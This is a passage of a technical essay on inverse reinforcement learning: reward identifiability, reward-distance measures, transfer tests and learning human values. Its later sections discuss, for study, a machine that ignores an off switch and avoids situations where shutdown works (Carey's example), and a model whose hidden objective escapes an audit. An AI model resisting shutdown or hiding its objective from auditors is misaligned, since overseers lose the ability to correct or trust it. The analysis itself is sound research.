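The second line makes v at least as high as the best achievable value in every state, so the third limits the gap between the best achievable return and the demonstrator's. Everything is linear in r and v, so this is a linear programme. The method then picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators, on average, from a poor policy, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues suggested for a single expert.

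For example, suppose there are three routes, A, B and C. One person always takes A, another always takes B, and the analyst knows that each gets at most 0.1 less reward than the best route would give. The rewards for A, B and C could then be (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), but not (0, 0, 1). The analyst learns that A and B are nearly as good as the best route, but the best may still be C, which nobody took.

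#### When more demonstrators help

The theory assumes that the declared bounds are high enough to include the true reward. Each new demonstrator can then only shrink the set of possible rewards or leave it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if ε for the new demonstrator is below α/|Z|, where Z is the set of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α here is the share of time the new one spends outside Z. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20 per cent of the time on others, an ε below 0.002 guarantees that the set shrinks. The set may still shrink if ε is higher.

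The remaining error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small bound. It can also be small when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if their behaviour is varied enough. In that case, for every seriously wrong reward, there must be evidence against it from at least one demonstrator whose declared bound is close to their actual loss. A very loose bound is safe but excludes almost no rewards.

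The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others'. Every demonstrator provided 100 runs of 40 steps, and the declared bound was always 0.1. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps (lower is better). The comparison method is a maximum-entropy model fitted to all the demonstrations together.

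| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Linear programme | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Linear programme | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew a different shortcut portal, 19 out of 20 ignored any given one. The maximum-entropy method treated the common behaviour as the preferred one and hardly improved with more data. The linear programme could combine what the demonstrators knew because it didn't require any demonstrator's behaviour to be typical of the best behaviour.

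A version with neural networks trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model preferred the correct response to one with a small error 64 per cent of the time after training on one demonstrator and 75 per cent after training on all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent that a constant reward would score.

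The analyst rarely knows the bounds. The paper suggests starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring constraint violations and performance on separate data. But a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies the linear programme even when every bound is zero. The analyst therefore can't find the right bounds by tightening them until no reward fits, and needs outside evidence of how good the demonstrators are.

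## How to test a recovered reward

Analysts usually test a fitted model on data held out from fitting. For a recovered reward, this catches faults such as overfitting or a cost curve of the wrong shape, but it can't distinguish between rewards that imply the same behaviour. The true and shaped rewards of the Home and Work commuter predict the same trips as long as the trains stay reliable, so they score the same however many trips are held out.

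Another common test is to train a new policy on the recovered reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) explains two ways this test can mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. A policy trained on it still goes to A, so the reward passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's last choice. A good reward can also fail the test, because training may not find a good policy for it.

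### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In a simulation, where the researcher knows the true reward, it is possible to compare the two rewards directly. Simply subtracting one table from the other would count differences of scale and shaping that leave behaviour unchanged. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that first remove such irrelevant differences. Choose any fixed policy, compute its value V in each state under the reward, and replace the reward with

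r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a] − V(s)

Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping give the same table. Dividing each table by its overall size, for example the square root of its summed squares, then removes differences in scale as well. The distance between the resulting tables ranges from 0 for rewards that rank all policies identically to 2 for exact opposites.

For the commuter, a convenient fixed policy is to stay put forever. Each entry below is then the gain, before dividing by size, from taking an action once instead of staying. When trains are unreliable, only 40 per cent of trips from Home succeed.

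| State and action | True reward, reliable trains | Shaped reward, reliable trains | True reward, unreliable trains | Shaped reward, unreliable trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home, go | 9 | 9 | 3.6 | −1.8 |
| Work, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work, go | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

The distance between the two rewards is zero when trains are reliable but 0.57 when they are unreliable, in which case the rewards disagree about whether to leave Home. A distance computed with the training dynamics therefore can't be relied on when conditions change. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be tested.

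They prove that if the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, then, by the true reward,

loss from switching to the first policy ≤ U × (best total − worst total) × distance

where U is a constant for the chosen environment and distance. They also prove a matching lower bound: a large distance means that some switch the learned reward approves of would be costly. But the theorem doesn't supply a value for U, so a distance of 0.1 can't be read as a 10 per cent loss.

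Gleave and colleagues had earlier proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which does not use the dynamics. Let m(s) be the average reward for a random action and random next state from s, and M the average of m over all states. EPIC replaces the reward with

R(s,a,s′) + γ m(s′) − m(s) − γM

which also cancels shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Over the four transitions in the commuter's log, the true and shaped rewards have a distance of zero. Over all eight combinations of starting place, action and destination, which include failed trips, the distance is 0.36. EPIC can thus give warning of a change in dynamics, provided that someone thought to include the transitions that the change would bring.

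EPIC also bounds the loss in unseen environments, but the bound can be very loose. For the commuter, with all eight transitions weighted equally, the bound is at least 900 times the EPIC distance. The commuter could lose at most 9, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.01.

Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss from optimising the wrong reward, and EPIC had 0.78. In a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate the distance by sampling, a shaped copy of the true reward scored 0.90 instead of 0. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the exact opposite of the true reward 1.71. The estimates ranked the four rewards correctly, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would have rejected a correct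 reward.

### When the comparison uses only logged transitions

The choice of transitions for comparing rewards matters most when they come from an expert. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward that equals the true one except near a remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On an expert's transitions, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, so an analyst who checked it only against demonstrations would have found it almost perfect. The distance was 0.017 on a random walker's transitions and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on this reward scored −30.4, against −5.2 for policies trained on the true one.

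A second difficulty is that a fixed log leaves out many combinations of start, action and end. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 of these, but someone who moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400. EPIC's averages include the impossible jumps, where a learned reward's values are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a measure that averages over more realistic transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) report that this measure is still very sensitive to transitions missing from the sample, and propose another that uses extra averaging terms to reduce this sensitivity. They consider STARC's value functions impractical to compute in large problems.

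All these measures compare the recovered reward with a reference, but the true reward is available only in benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from different methods or data sets with one another and putting more trust in the larger clusters. Nyanhongo and colleagues similarly used distances between inferred rewards to identify which agent had produced a given set of behaviour. Agreement between methods is weak evidence when they share an assumption, because methods that all set the same wrong anchor will form a tight cluster around the wrong reward.

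### Retraining in altered conditions

A transfer test changes the environment, trains a new policy there on the recovered reward, and scores that policy by the true reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran two such tests in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, a point had to go around the left side of a wall to reach a goal in the original maze, and around the right side in the altered one. Only the policy trained on their method's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. With rewards that could depend on the action, the point followed the old path, which was now blocked.

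In the second test, a four-legged simulated robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With a policy trained on the state-only reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130. With a policy copied from the healthy robot, it scored −59 and did not move forwards. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, so the recovered reward was useful but much less effective than the original.

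Later researchers had trouble getting the same results. *f-IRL* (2020), which introduced a competing method, reports that its own runs of the adversarial method did not match the published score on the disabled robot. In the maze, Gleave and colleagues found that the policy the adversarial method trained alongside its state-only reward scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. But a fresh policy trained on the finished reward scored −27.3 in the same maze and −22.7 with the wall moved. They suggest that the reward was reasonable only on the transitions that the first policy took. A new policy starts out taking other transitions, so retraining from scratch is a stricter test even when the environment has not changed.

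*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) attributes such failures to unstable training rather than to the method. It argues that large environments almost always satisfy a rank condition under which the reward transfers. But this condition can't be sufficient, because a process that alternates between one day state and one night state satisfies it without revealing which state the expert prefers. It may still help to follow the paper's advice and use a stable training algorithm while learning the reward, then a more data-efficient one when retraining.

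The 2026 experiments by Villin and colleagues, which tested rewards in 1,000 unseen environments, included as a control RIME, an imitation method that learns a single policy from experts in several environments without using a reward. When the training environments all differed to a similar degree, RIME's worst loss, multiplied by 100, was 4.9, compared with 2.9 for the best inferred reward and 18.2 for a reward inferred from one environment. A policy can therefore do fairly well on a transfer test without a reward if its training was varied enough. When the training environments included near-duplicates and unusual environments, RIME's loss rose to 24.5, while the best inferred reward's was 12.6. Using the classifier score from GAIL as a reward gave a loss of 96.1.

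*ConTraIRL* (2026) studies transfer to new combinations of dynamics and goals, where the learner has seen the target's dynamics and its goal, but never together. Such a test can expose a reward that only encodes what to do for each pairing seen in training.

Most of these tests rely on a simulator and a known true reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an analyst who has demonstrations from one environment and a limited record of transitions from another. The resulting error comes from both the reward estimate and the target environment's dynamics, so a poor result alone doesn't show which one caused it.

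With a single log, the nearest substitute is to hold out a period when conditions changed. For the commuter, that could be the engineering works, if the commuter knew about them. The analyst fits the reward to the months before the works and predicts the months during them. With about 200 observations at Home, the gap between the true reward's prediction (65 per cent) and the wrongly anchored reward's prediction (71 per cent) would be twice the sampling error. Holding out randomly chosen days from normal months would never distinguish the two rewards.

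### What the Google Maps study measured

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) fitted 360 million reward parameters, most of them for individual road segments, to 110 million trips. It split two weeks of trips by date into training and evaluation sets, and counted a recommended route as correct if it matched the traveller's route exactly. The baseline was the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

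Worldwide, the share of driving routes matched exactly rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, which is the 16 per cent relative improvement. The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and comes from a smaller test in nine metropolitan areas. This is a real gain on a hard task, and it includes modest transfer, because the same road rewards serve every destination. But the roads and conditions stayed nearly the same, and slightly more than half of the driving routes still didn't match exactly.

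Rawat and Rust say that the trip data revealed how travellers weigh things like hills, safety and scenery, but the study lists none of these among its road features, which are predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit, road type and changes of street name. Travellers were also using the app's navigation during the recorded trips, so some of the agreement may come from drivers following its directions.

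An example from Nottingham shows how a reward can improve predictions without describing a preference. The map marked a convenient road as private because of a gate, so the existing penalties steered routes away from the road. In fact, the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the error, although drivers presumably have no preference for passing the gate. If someone corrected the map but kept the learned reward, it could draw traffic onto that road.

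The scores also differed little between theories of how travellers plan. In the nine areas, three planning models with the same flexible form of reward matched 49.9, 50.1 and 50.3 per cent of driving routes. The measures of fit also ranked rewards differently. With the best of those planning models, a reward with a parameter for each road segment matched 49.3 per cent of routes and a neural network matched 46.3 per cent, but the network was far better at assigning probabilities to the routes people took. According to the study, its policy will learn some rewards that don't reflect travellers' true preferences.

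### A procedure for a single log

When an analyst has no true reward, simulator or change of conditions, the remaining option is to test the conclusions instead of the reward:

1. Write down the questions that the reward has to answer, before looking at any estimates.
2. Refit the reward with every normalisation that seems plausible, including different anchor values.
3. Repeat this with different dynamics, covering sampling error, untried actions and what the expert may have believed.
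4. Repeat it again with different discount factors, noise levels and rules for how the expert makes mistakes.
5. Discard refits that predict held-out data clearly worse than the others. For each one left, solve the planning problem again under the conditions in each question.
6. Keep an answer only if all the remaining refits give it, and report a range for the rest.

This example applies the procedure to the commuter, who takes the better action 71 per cent of the time in both places. The first refit uses the correct anchors, 0 for staying at Home and 1 for going home from Work, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. The next four each change one assumption. The last uses the shaped reward and assumes a commuter who aims for the best action but slips 29 per cent of the time, however much reward a slip loses. Each entry is the predicted percentage of times the commuter tries to leave Home, assuming the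 commuter knows about the new conditions.

| Refit | Bonus of 0.9 for setting out | Only 40% of trips succeed | Locked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct anchors | 78 | 65 | 50 |
| Both anchors set to 0 | 78 | 71 | 71 |
| γ = 0.8 | 79 | 64 | 52 |
| Commuter normally expects 80% of trips to succeed | 79 | 67 | 54 |
| α = 2 | 74 | 68 | 61 |
| Random slips, shaped reward | 71 | 29 | 29 |

All six refits reproduce the original log exactly and predict that a bonus won't make the commuter leave less often. Five of them predict that the commuter will usually still set out when the trains are unreliable, but the log supports the sixth equally well, so the analyst needs a reason other than the majority to drop it. In a larger log, a slip rate that varied between states would be evidence against random slips, but here the rate is 29 per cent in both. Evidence from elsewhere that people don't mind the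 journey would count against the shaped reward, which contains a penalty of 9 for setting out. Dropping the sixth refit narrows the predictions for unreliable trains to between 64 and 71 per cent, but those for the locked door still range from 50 to 71 per cent.

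## What this means for learning human values from behaviour

Stuart Russell, who posed the inverse problem for machine learning in 1998, has since argued that AI systems should learn their objectives from what people do. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks this fails outside the laboratory because people can seldom specify what they want completely and correctly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out his alternative in three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. This behaviour goes beyond demonstrations to include inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures (Russell, 2022, *If We Succeed*).

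The difficulties with fixed demonstrations have very different effects depending on what the learned reward is for. It may only need to be good enough for one task, such as recommending routes on roads people already drive, or a powerful system may need to optimise it safely in situations no human has faced.

| Difficulty | One familiar task | Situations no human has faced |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Harmless while the dynamics stay the same | Can reverse the best decision |
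| Gaps in the log | Manageable if the system keeps to recorded actions | The log has no record of the situation |
| The expert's false beliefs | The system repeats the expert's mistakes | The system treats the mistakes as wishes and pursues them elsewhere |
| A wrong model of human error | Often harmless if the expert usually acts well | Determines where the system departs from what people do |
| Unknown scale of the reward | Harmless when serving one person | Distorts trade-offs between people |

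Errors in the reward are also more harmful when the optimiser is powerful, because it searches for high-scoring options and so tends to find ones whose rewards are overestimated. If 1,000 options are all worth 0 and their estimated rewards have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will typically be about 3.2. This problem is much smaller for a route planner that chooses among five familiar roads.

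Nearly all the methods covered so far also assume that the expert's reward stays the same. Russell points out that people's preferences change with experience, so a machine has to decide whether to serve the preferences a person has in 2022 or the ones they will have in 2035. The machine might also gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

### Christiano's objection

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano asks how to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited time and computing power to study it. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

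The table lists what the person would do in every situation, including behind a locked door or with unreliable trains. But it doesn't separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, which is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe in terms of planners and rewards. A more accurate model of the person doesn't help, because even a perfect one only reproduces the person's behaviour. To do better than the person, a machine has to identify which parts of that behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

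The softmax commuter leaves Home 71 per cent of the time. The commuter's other choices may be mistakes, or the commuter may have private reasons for them, such as feeling ill that day. Both explanations fit the log equally well. Suppose a machine takes over and always sends the commuter to Work. This raises the value of starting at Home from 6.4 to 9 if the other choices were mistakes, but lowers it from 12.4 to 9 if the commuter had private reasons for them.

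Christiano accepts that simple models of human error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. He also expects a good model of human imperfection to be no easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

Russell acknowledges the problem. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the person wanted to lose. He treats human error as a research problem to solve within his approach, by modelling how people actually think. Skalse and Abate's result on Boltzmann rationality gives him some support, since an analyst can find the right optimal policy with a wrong error model, provided the expert takes the best actions most often. But that result concerns the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, and in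 a situation no human has faced, there is no most frequent action to learn from.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, treats a person and a machine as two players in what researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the machine's action and parameters θ that describe what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a prior probability for each possible θ and updates it after each of the person's actions:

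P(θ | action) ∝ P(θ) × P(action | θ)

The last factor is a model of how the person chooses, so an assistance game also needs an error model.

The machine never has to settle on one reward, and it can learn from conditions that the original log didn't include. Suppose the log makes it equally likely that the commuter likes being at Work or enjoys setting out, the two rewards that differ only by a wrong anchor. If the door at Home is then locked, a commuter who likes being at Work will try it half the time, and one who enjoys setting out will try it 71 per cent of the time. If the commuter tries the door on 25 of 50 occasions, the odds that they like being at Work rise to about 130 to 1. An offline analyst cannot collect these observations.

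The person may also behave differently because the machine is watching. They can deliberately teach the machine, and the machine can interpret their actions as teaching. *If We Succeed* gives this as the main difference from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose it estimates that a plan is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. If the person can veto the plan and blocks it only when it is bad, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person misjudges the plan with probability e, the expected value is 6 − 10e, which is still better than going ahead when e is below 0.4. If the machine were already certain that the plan was good, a veto would not raise its estimate of the expected value.

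#### When the prior excludes the truth

If the prior gives the true reward no probability, no evidence can change that, because the update multiplies zero by another number. The machine instead becomes more confident in whichever wrong reward predicts the person's behaviour best. The guarantee that such a machine won't make people worse off depends on which rewards the prior includes, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* acknowledges.

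In a numerical example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine is limited to 2 and 54 as possible values of the risky action. Both are above 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and the true value is −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other cases add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so people would be better off without the machine.

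An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects to lose reward by obeying and so ignores it. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can.

Carey notes that the earlier guarantees hold if the prior and the reward model are free of errors. In practice, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement over whether it is good or bad that a machine's deference depends on its uncertainty. It is good if the machine's confidence is justified, but an off switch exists mainly for cases where that confidence is unjustified.

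A broad prior doesn't remove the need for an error model either. Suppose the machine gives equal probability to two hypotheses about a commuter: that he wants to be at Work and plans well, or that he hates Work and always picks the worst option. Both predict the same behaviour, so nothing he does will change the odds, and every plan has an expected value of zero because the two rewards cancel. Asking him doesn't help, since someone who always picks the worst option would also give the worst answer.

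#### A test in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20. A person builds a house in Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both players gain one point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one point for each mistake. The assistant predicts the finished house and the person's next action with a neural network, then uses these predictions to search ahead and choose its own action.

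With a simulated person, the game-trained assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 per cent and saved the person about four actions. Real participants rated the game-trained assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When the game-trained assistant made the walls too tall and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

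Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people build to train the assistant. Models that maximised reward finished at least 79 per cent of the house in three minutes, while people finished 25 per cent. Models cloned from 18 recorded sessions predicted individual actions much better but finished only about 9 per cent. A planner guided by a cloned model predicted actions nearly as well, worked at about human speed and produced the best assistants.

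This supports Christiano's view that the error model is central, but it also shows that a little data can be enough to build a useful one. Laidlaw and colleagues could separate participants' errors from their goals because they had given each participant the blueprint, and nobody has such a blueprint for what people want from a city or a government. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the true goal was never far outside the prior.

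Planning in these games is also hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning over all the machine's possible beliefs is still too slow to use during an interaction, even after an exponential improvement over the original approach. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version where the players learn over repeated rounds. These algorithms guarantee about 63 per cent of the best achievable reward in the long run, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in the class NP.

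Russell doesn't expect machines ever to learn exactly what people want. In an October 2026 interview reported in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called perfectly aligned machines an unattainable goal and objected to the idea that developers can finish aligning a system before they leave it to run.

### Imitating people instead

Another response is to copy what people do without inferring what they want. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced system trained to imitate humans probably wouldn't cause human extinction, and rebut six arguments that it might. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had earlier proved a supporting result, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, for an imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the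 demonstrator acting throughout, they give an upper bound on its probability when the imitator acts. This imitator needs to ask less and less often, but one with only a fixed log can't ask at all.

Imitation gives up the chance to improve on people's decisions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objected early on that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it imitates, apart from gains in speed and consistency. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly said there was no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond those people's ability.

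Imitation can also lose the benefit of the expert's private information, as it would with Zurcher's buses. If the commuter had private reasons for staying at Home, a machine that copied the commuter by staying at random 29 per cent of the time would lower the value of starting at Home from 12.4 to 6.4, which is worse than always going to Work.

Imitation also doesn't necessarily keep a system at a human level of ability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train AI systems on nearly all available text rather than on one person's behaviour. A system that combined this breadth of knowledge with fast search and rapid communication between many copies of itself could exceed any individual's abilities.

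Developers usually train an imitator further with reinforcement learning and penalise it for moving too far from the original. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty isn't a reliable safeguard when the original is a Bayesian predictor of human behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious predictor can rule out few actions, so it gives some probability to actions that no demonstrator would take. If it gives such an action a probability of 1 per cent, the usual penalty for always taking that action is only about 4.6 (the natural log of 100) times the penalty's weight, which a large enough reward outweighs.

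*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which Russell co-wrote, proposes as a remedy an imitator that asks for help when its plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. The 2024 version says that nobody yet knows how to approximate this tractably, and that the paper's negative results concern an idealised learning algorithm.

### Language models as a source of assumptions about people

Language models may be able to supply some of the missing assumptions about people. Their training text includes advice, apologies, complaints and regrets, and these show what people consider a mistake, which a log of actions rarely does.

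Laidlaw and colleagues propose, but have not tested, using a language model in this way in future assistance games. Researchers would write a large set of tasks that people might want done, prompt one language model to act as a person with one of those tasks, and train an assistant to help without seeing the task, which would give it a reason to ask questions. A second language model that knows the task would judge whether the assistant had succeeded, so fooling the simulated person wouldn't help the assistant.

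*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) suggests a different source of prior knowledge. It argues that human values have a rational structure, so a system can infer some of a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. For example, a person's desire to stay healthy is a reason to expect them to care about clean air, even if they have never had to choose it.

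Christiano's objection still applies here. A good language model predicts both foolish and wise behaviour, so someone must decide which of its predictions describe what people want. The model can also predict how people judge one another's mistakes, and this can help where people agree. Almost everyone would say that the student who missed a deadline had planned badly and didn't want to fail. But people disagree about many biases, and they have written little or nothing about situations nobody has faced.

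The evidence so far is indirect. The Minecraft experiments show that models built from human data can be better than models built on an assumption of rationality, but not that a language model can recover a real person's values.

### What comparisons between outputs reveal

Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such choices, is the softmax rule with two options:

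P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(p,A) − R(p,B))/α))

where p is the prompt. If people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 88 per cent of the time, then with α = 1 the rewards differ by 1 and 2. The model predicts that people will prefer A to C 95 per cent of the time, and a clearly different rate would be evidence against it.

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding a constant c(p) to the reward of every answer to prompt p therefore doesn't change its value, so 1,000 prompts leave 1,000 unknown constants. A neural network trained on comparisons still gives every answer a single score, but the data don't constrain how scores compare across prompts.

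The constants don't affect which answer to a given prompt is best. They matter if a system chooses among prompts, for example by deciding whose request to spend more time on, or if its answers influence what the user asks next. If the reward model adds 100 to every answer to a request for a joke, an assistant trained over whole conversations will steer users towards asking for jokes.

Comparisons of whole sequences of actions leave a related ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that unlimited noisy comparisons determine the reward only up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and arbitrary rewards for transitions that can't occur. If people only compare sequences with the same start, the potential can also differ between starting states, which is the per-prompt constant again.

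That paper is part of a research agenda by Joar Skalse, along with the work on misspecification and the STARC distances. The agenda covers which sources of data are good enough for which uses, how wrong a model of the person can be, and how to measure the resulting error in the reward. The results are fairly encouraging for single tasks, since both softmax demonstrations and comparisons of whole sequences identify the ranking of all policies in the original environment.

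Comparisons can also cover events that don't appear in any log. A commuter whose trains always ran can still say whether an hour spent waiting for a cancelled train would be worse than an hour at home. The answer would help to show whether a penalty for setting out is a real dislike of travelling or only an effect of shaping. But the commuter is judging something they haven't experienced and may judge it wrongly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors in such judgements depend only on the difference in reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that people can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, and those errors depend on more than the difference in reward.

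### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Writing text is an unusually convenient problem for inverse reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. The analyst therefore knows the dynamics exactly, and each action has only one possible outcome. This removes the double-sampling problem and lets the analyst generate as many fresh runs as adversarial methods need. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys the growing literature.

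#### Training through a learned reward

Developers usually teach a language model from demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to a form of IQ-Learn without discounting. With α = 1, the log-probability of each token is

log π(token | text) = r + V(text with the token) − V(text)

If the demonstrator follows the softmax rule, the intermediate values cancel when we add up the log-probabilities along a complete answer, leaving its total reward minus V(prompt). Log-probabilities then rank answers to the same prompt correctly, but we can't use them to compare answers to different prompts, because V(prompt) is unknown and can differ between prompts.

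*Beyond Imitation* uses this result to train the model further with reinforcement learning. Log-probabilities are never positive, so using them directly as rewards would penalise every extra token. The method instead rewards each token by how much its log-probability has risen since an earlier stage of fine-tuning. The shaping terms are mostly harmless in pure text generation, because adding a token always has the same effect. They could be harmful when a model uses tools or talks to people, because the replies it receives are then part of the dynamics.

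*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an adversarial method, R-AIRL, to learn a reward from experts' written reasoning. On tests of school mathematics, general knowledge and medical reasoning, training with this reward worked better than supervised fine-tuning in most settings. Using the reward to choose among several answers raised the share of correct first choices by up to 17.4 percentage points. The reward also located errors in reasoning with up to 86.1 per cent accuracy. These are practical gains on one kind of task, and they don't require the learned reward to match what the experts cared about.

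#### Inferring what a trained model optimises

An auditor can also treat a language model as the expert and infer its reward function from its outputs. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tested this on models whose objective they knew. They trained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they collected one continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model and one from the original model, and treated the trained model's continuation as preferred.

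They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of the text, with Bradley–Terry noise. They estimated a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single set. They split the data into five rounds and used each round's distribution as the prior for the next.

To test the result, Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing broken fragments. With the rewards from later rounds, its output stayed fluent and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier. In a separate test on helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the preferred answer about 73 per cent of the time, and using a model eight times larger improved this by less than half a percentage point.

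Bou and colleagues also report that the distribution over weights narrowed in every round, and take this as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. But their approximation treats the weights as independent, so it can narrow even when the data leave the weights undetermined. Suppose two features always change together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data measure the sum with a variance of 1/99, the approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.01, but the correct variance is about 0.5 because one weight can rise as the other falls.

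A similar problem affects the check for unfamiliar text. The uncertainty in the reward had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this uncertainty grows almost automatically with the size of the features. An auditor can use high uncertainty to flag unusual text, but low uncertainty doesn't show that the inferred reward is right.

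The retraining test is stronger evidence because it shows what happens when someone optimises the reward. But it covers only the task that produced the data, and Bou and colleagues could judge success because they had the true classifier. An auditor who suspects that a deployed model has a hidden objective has no true classifier to compare against. If the model behaves differently only in situations missing from the audit, the inferred reward won't reflect that difference.
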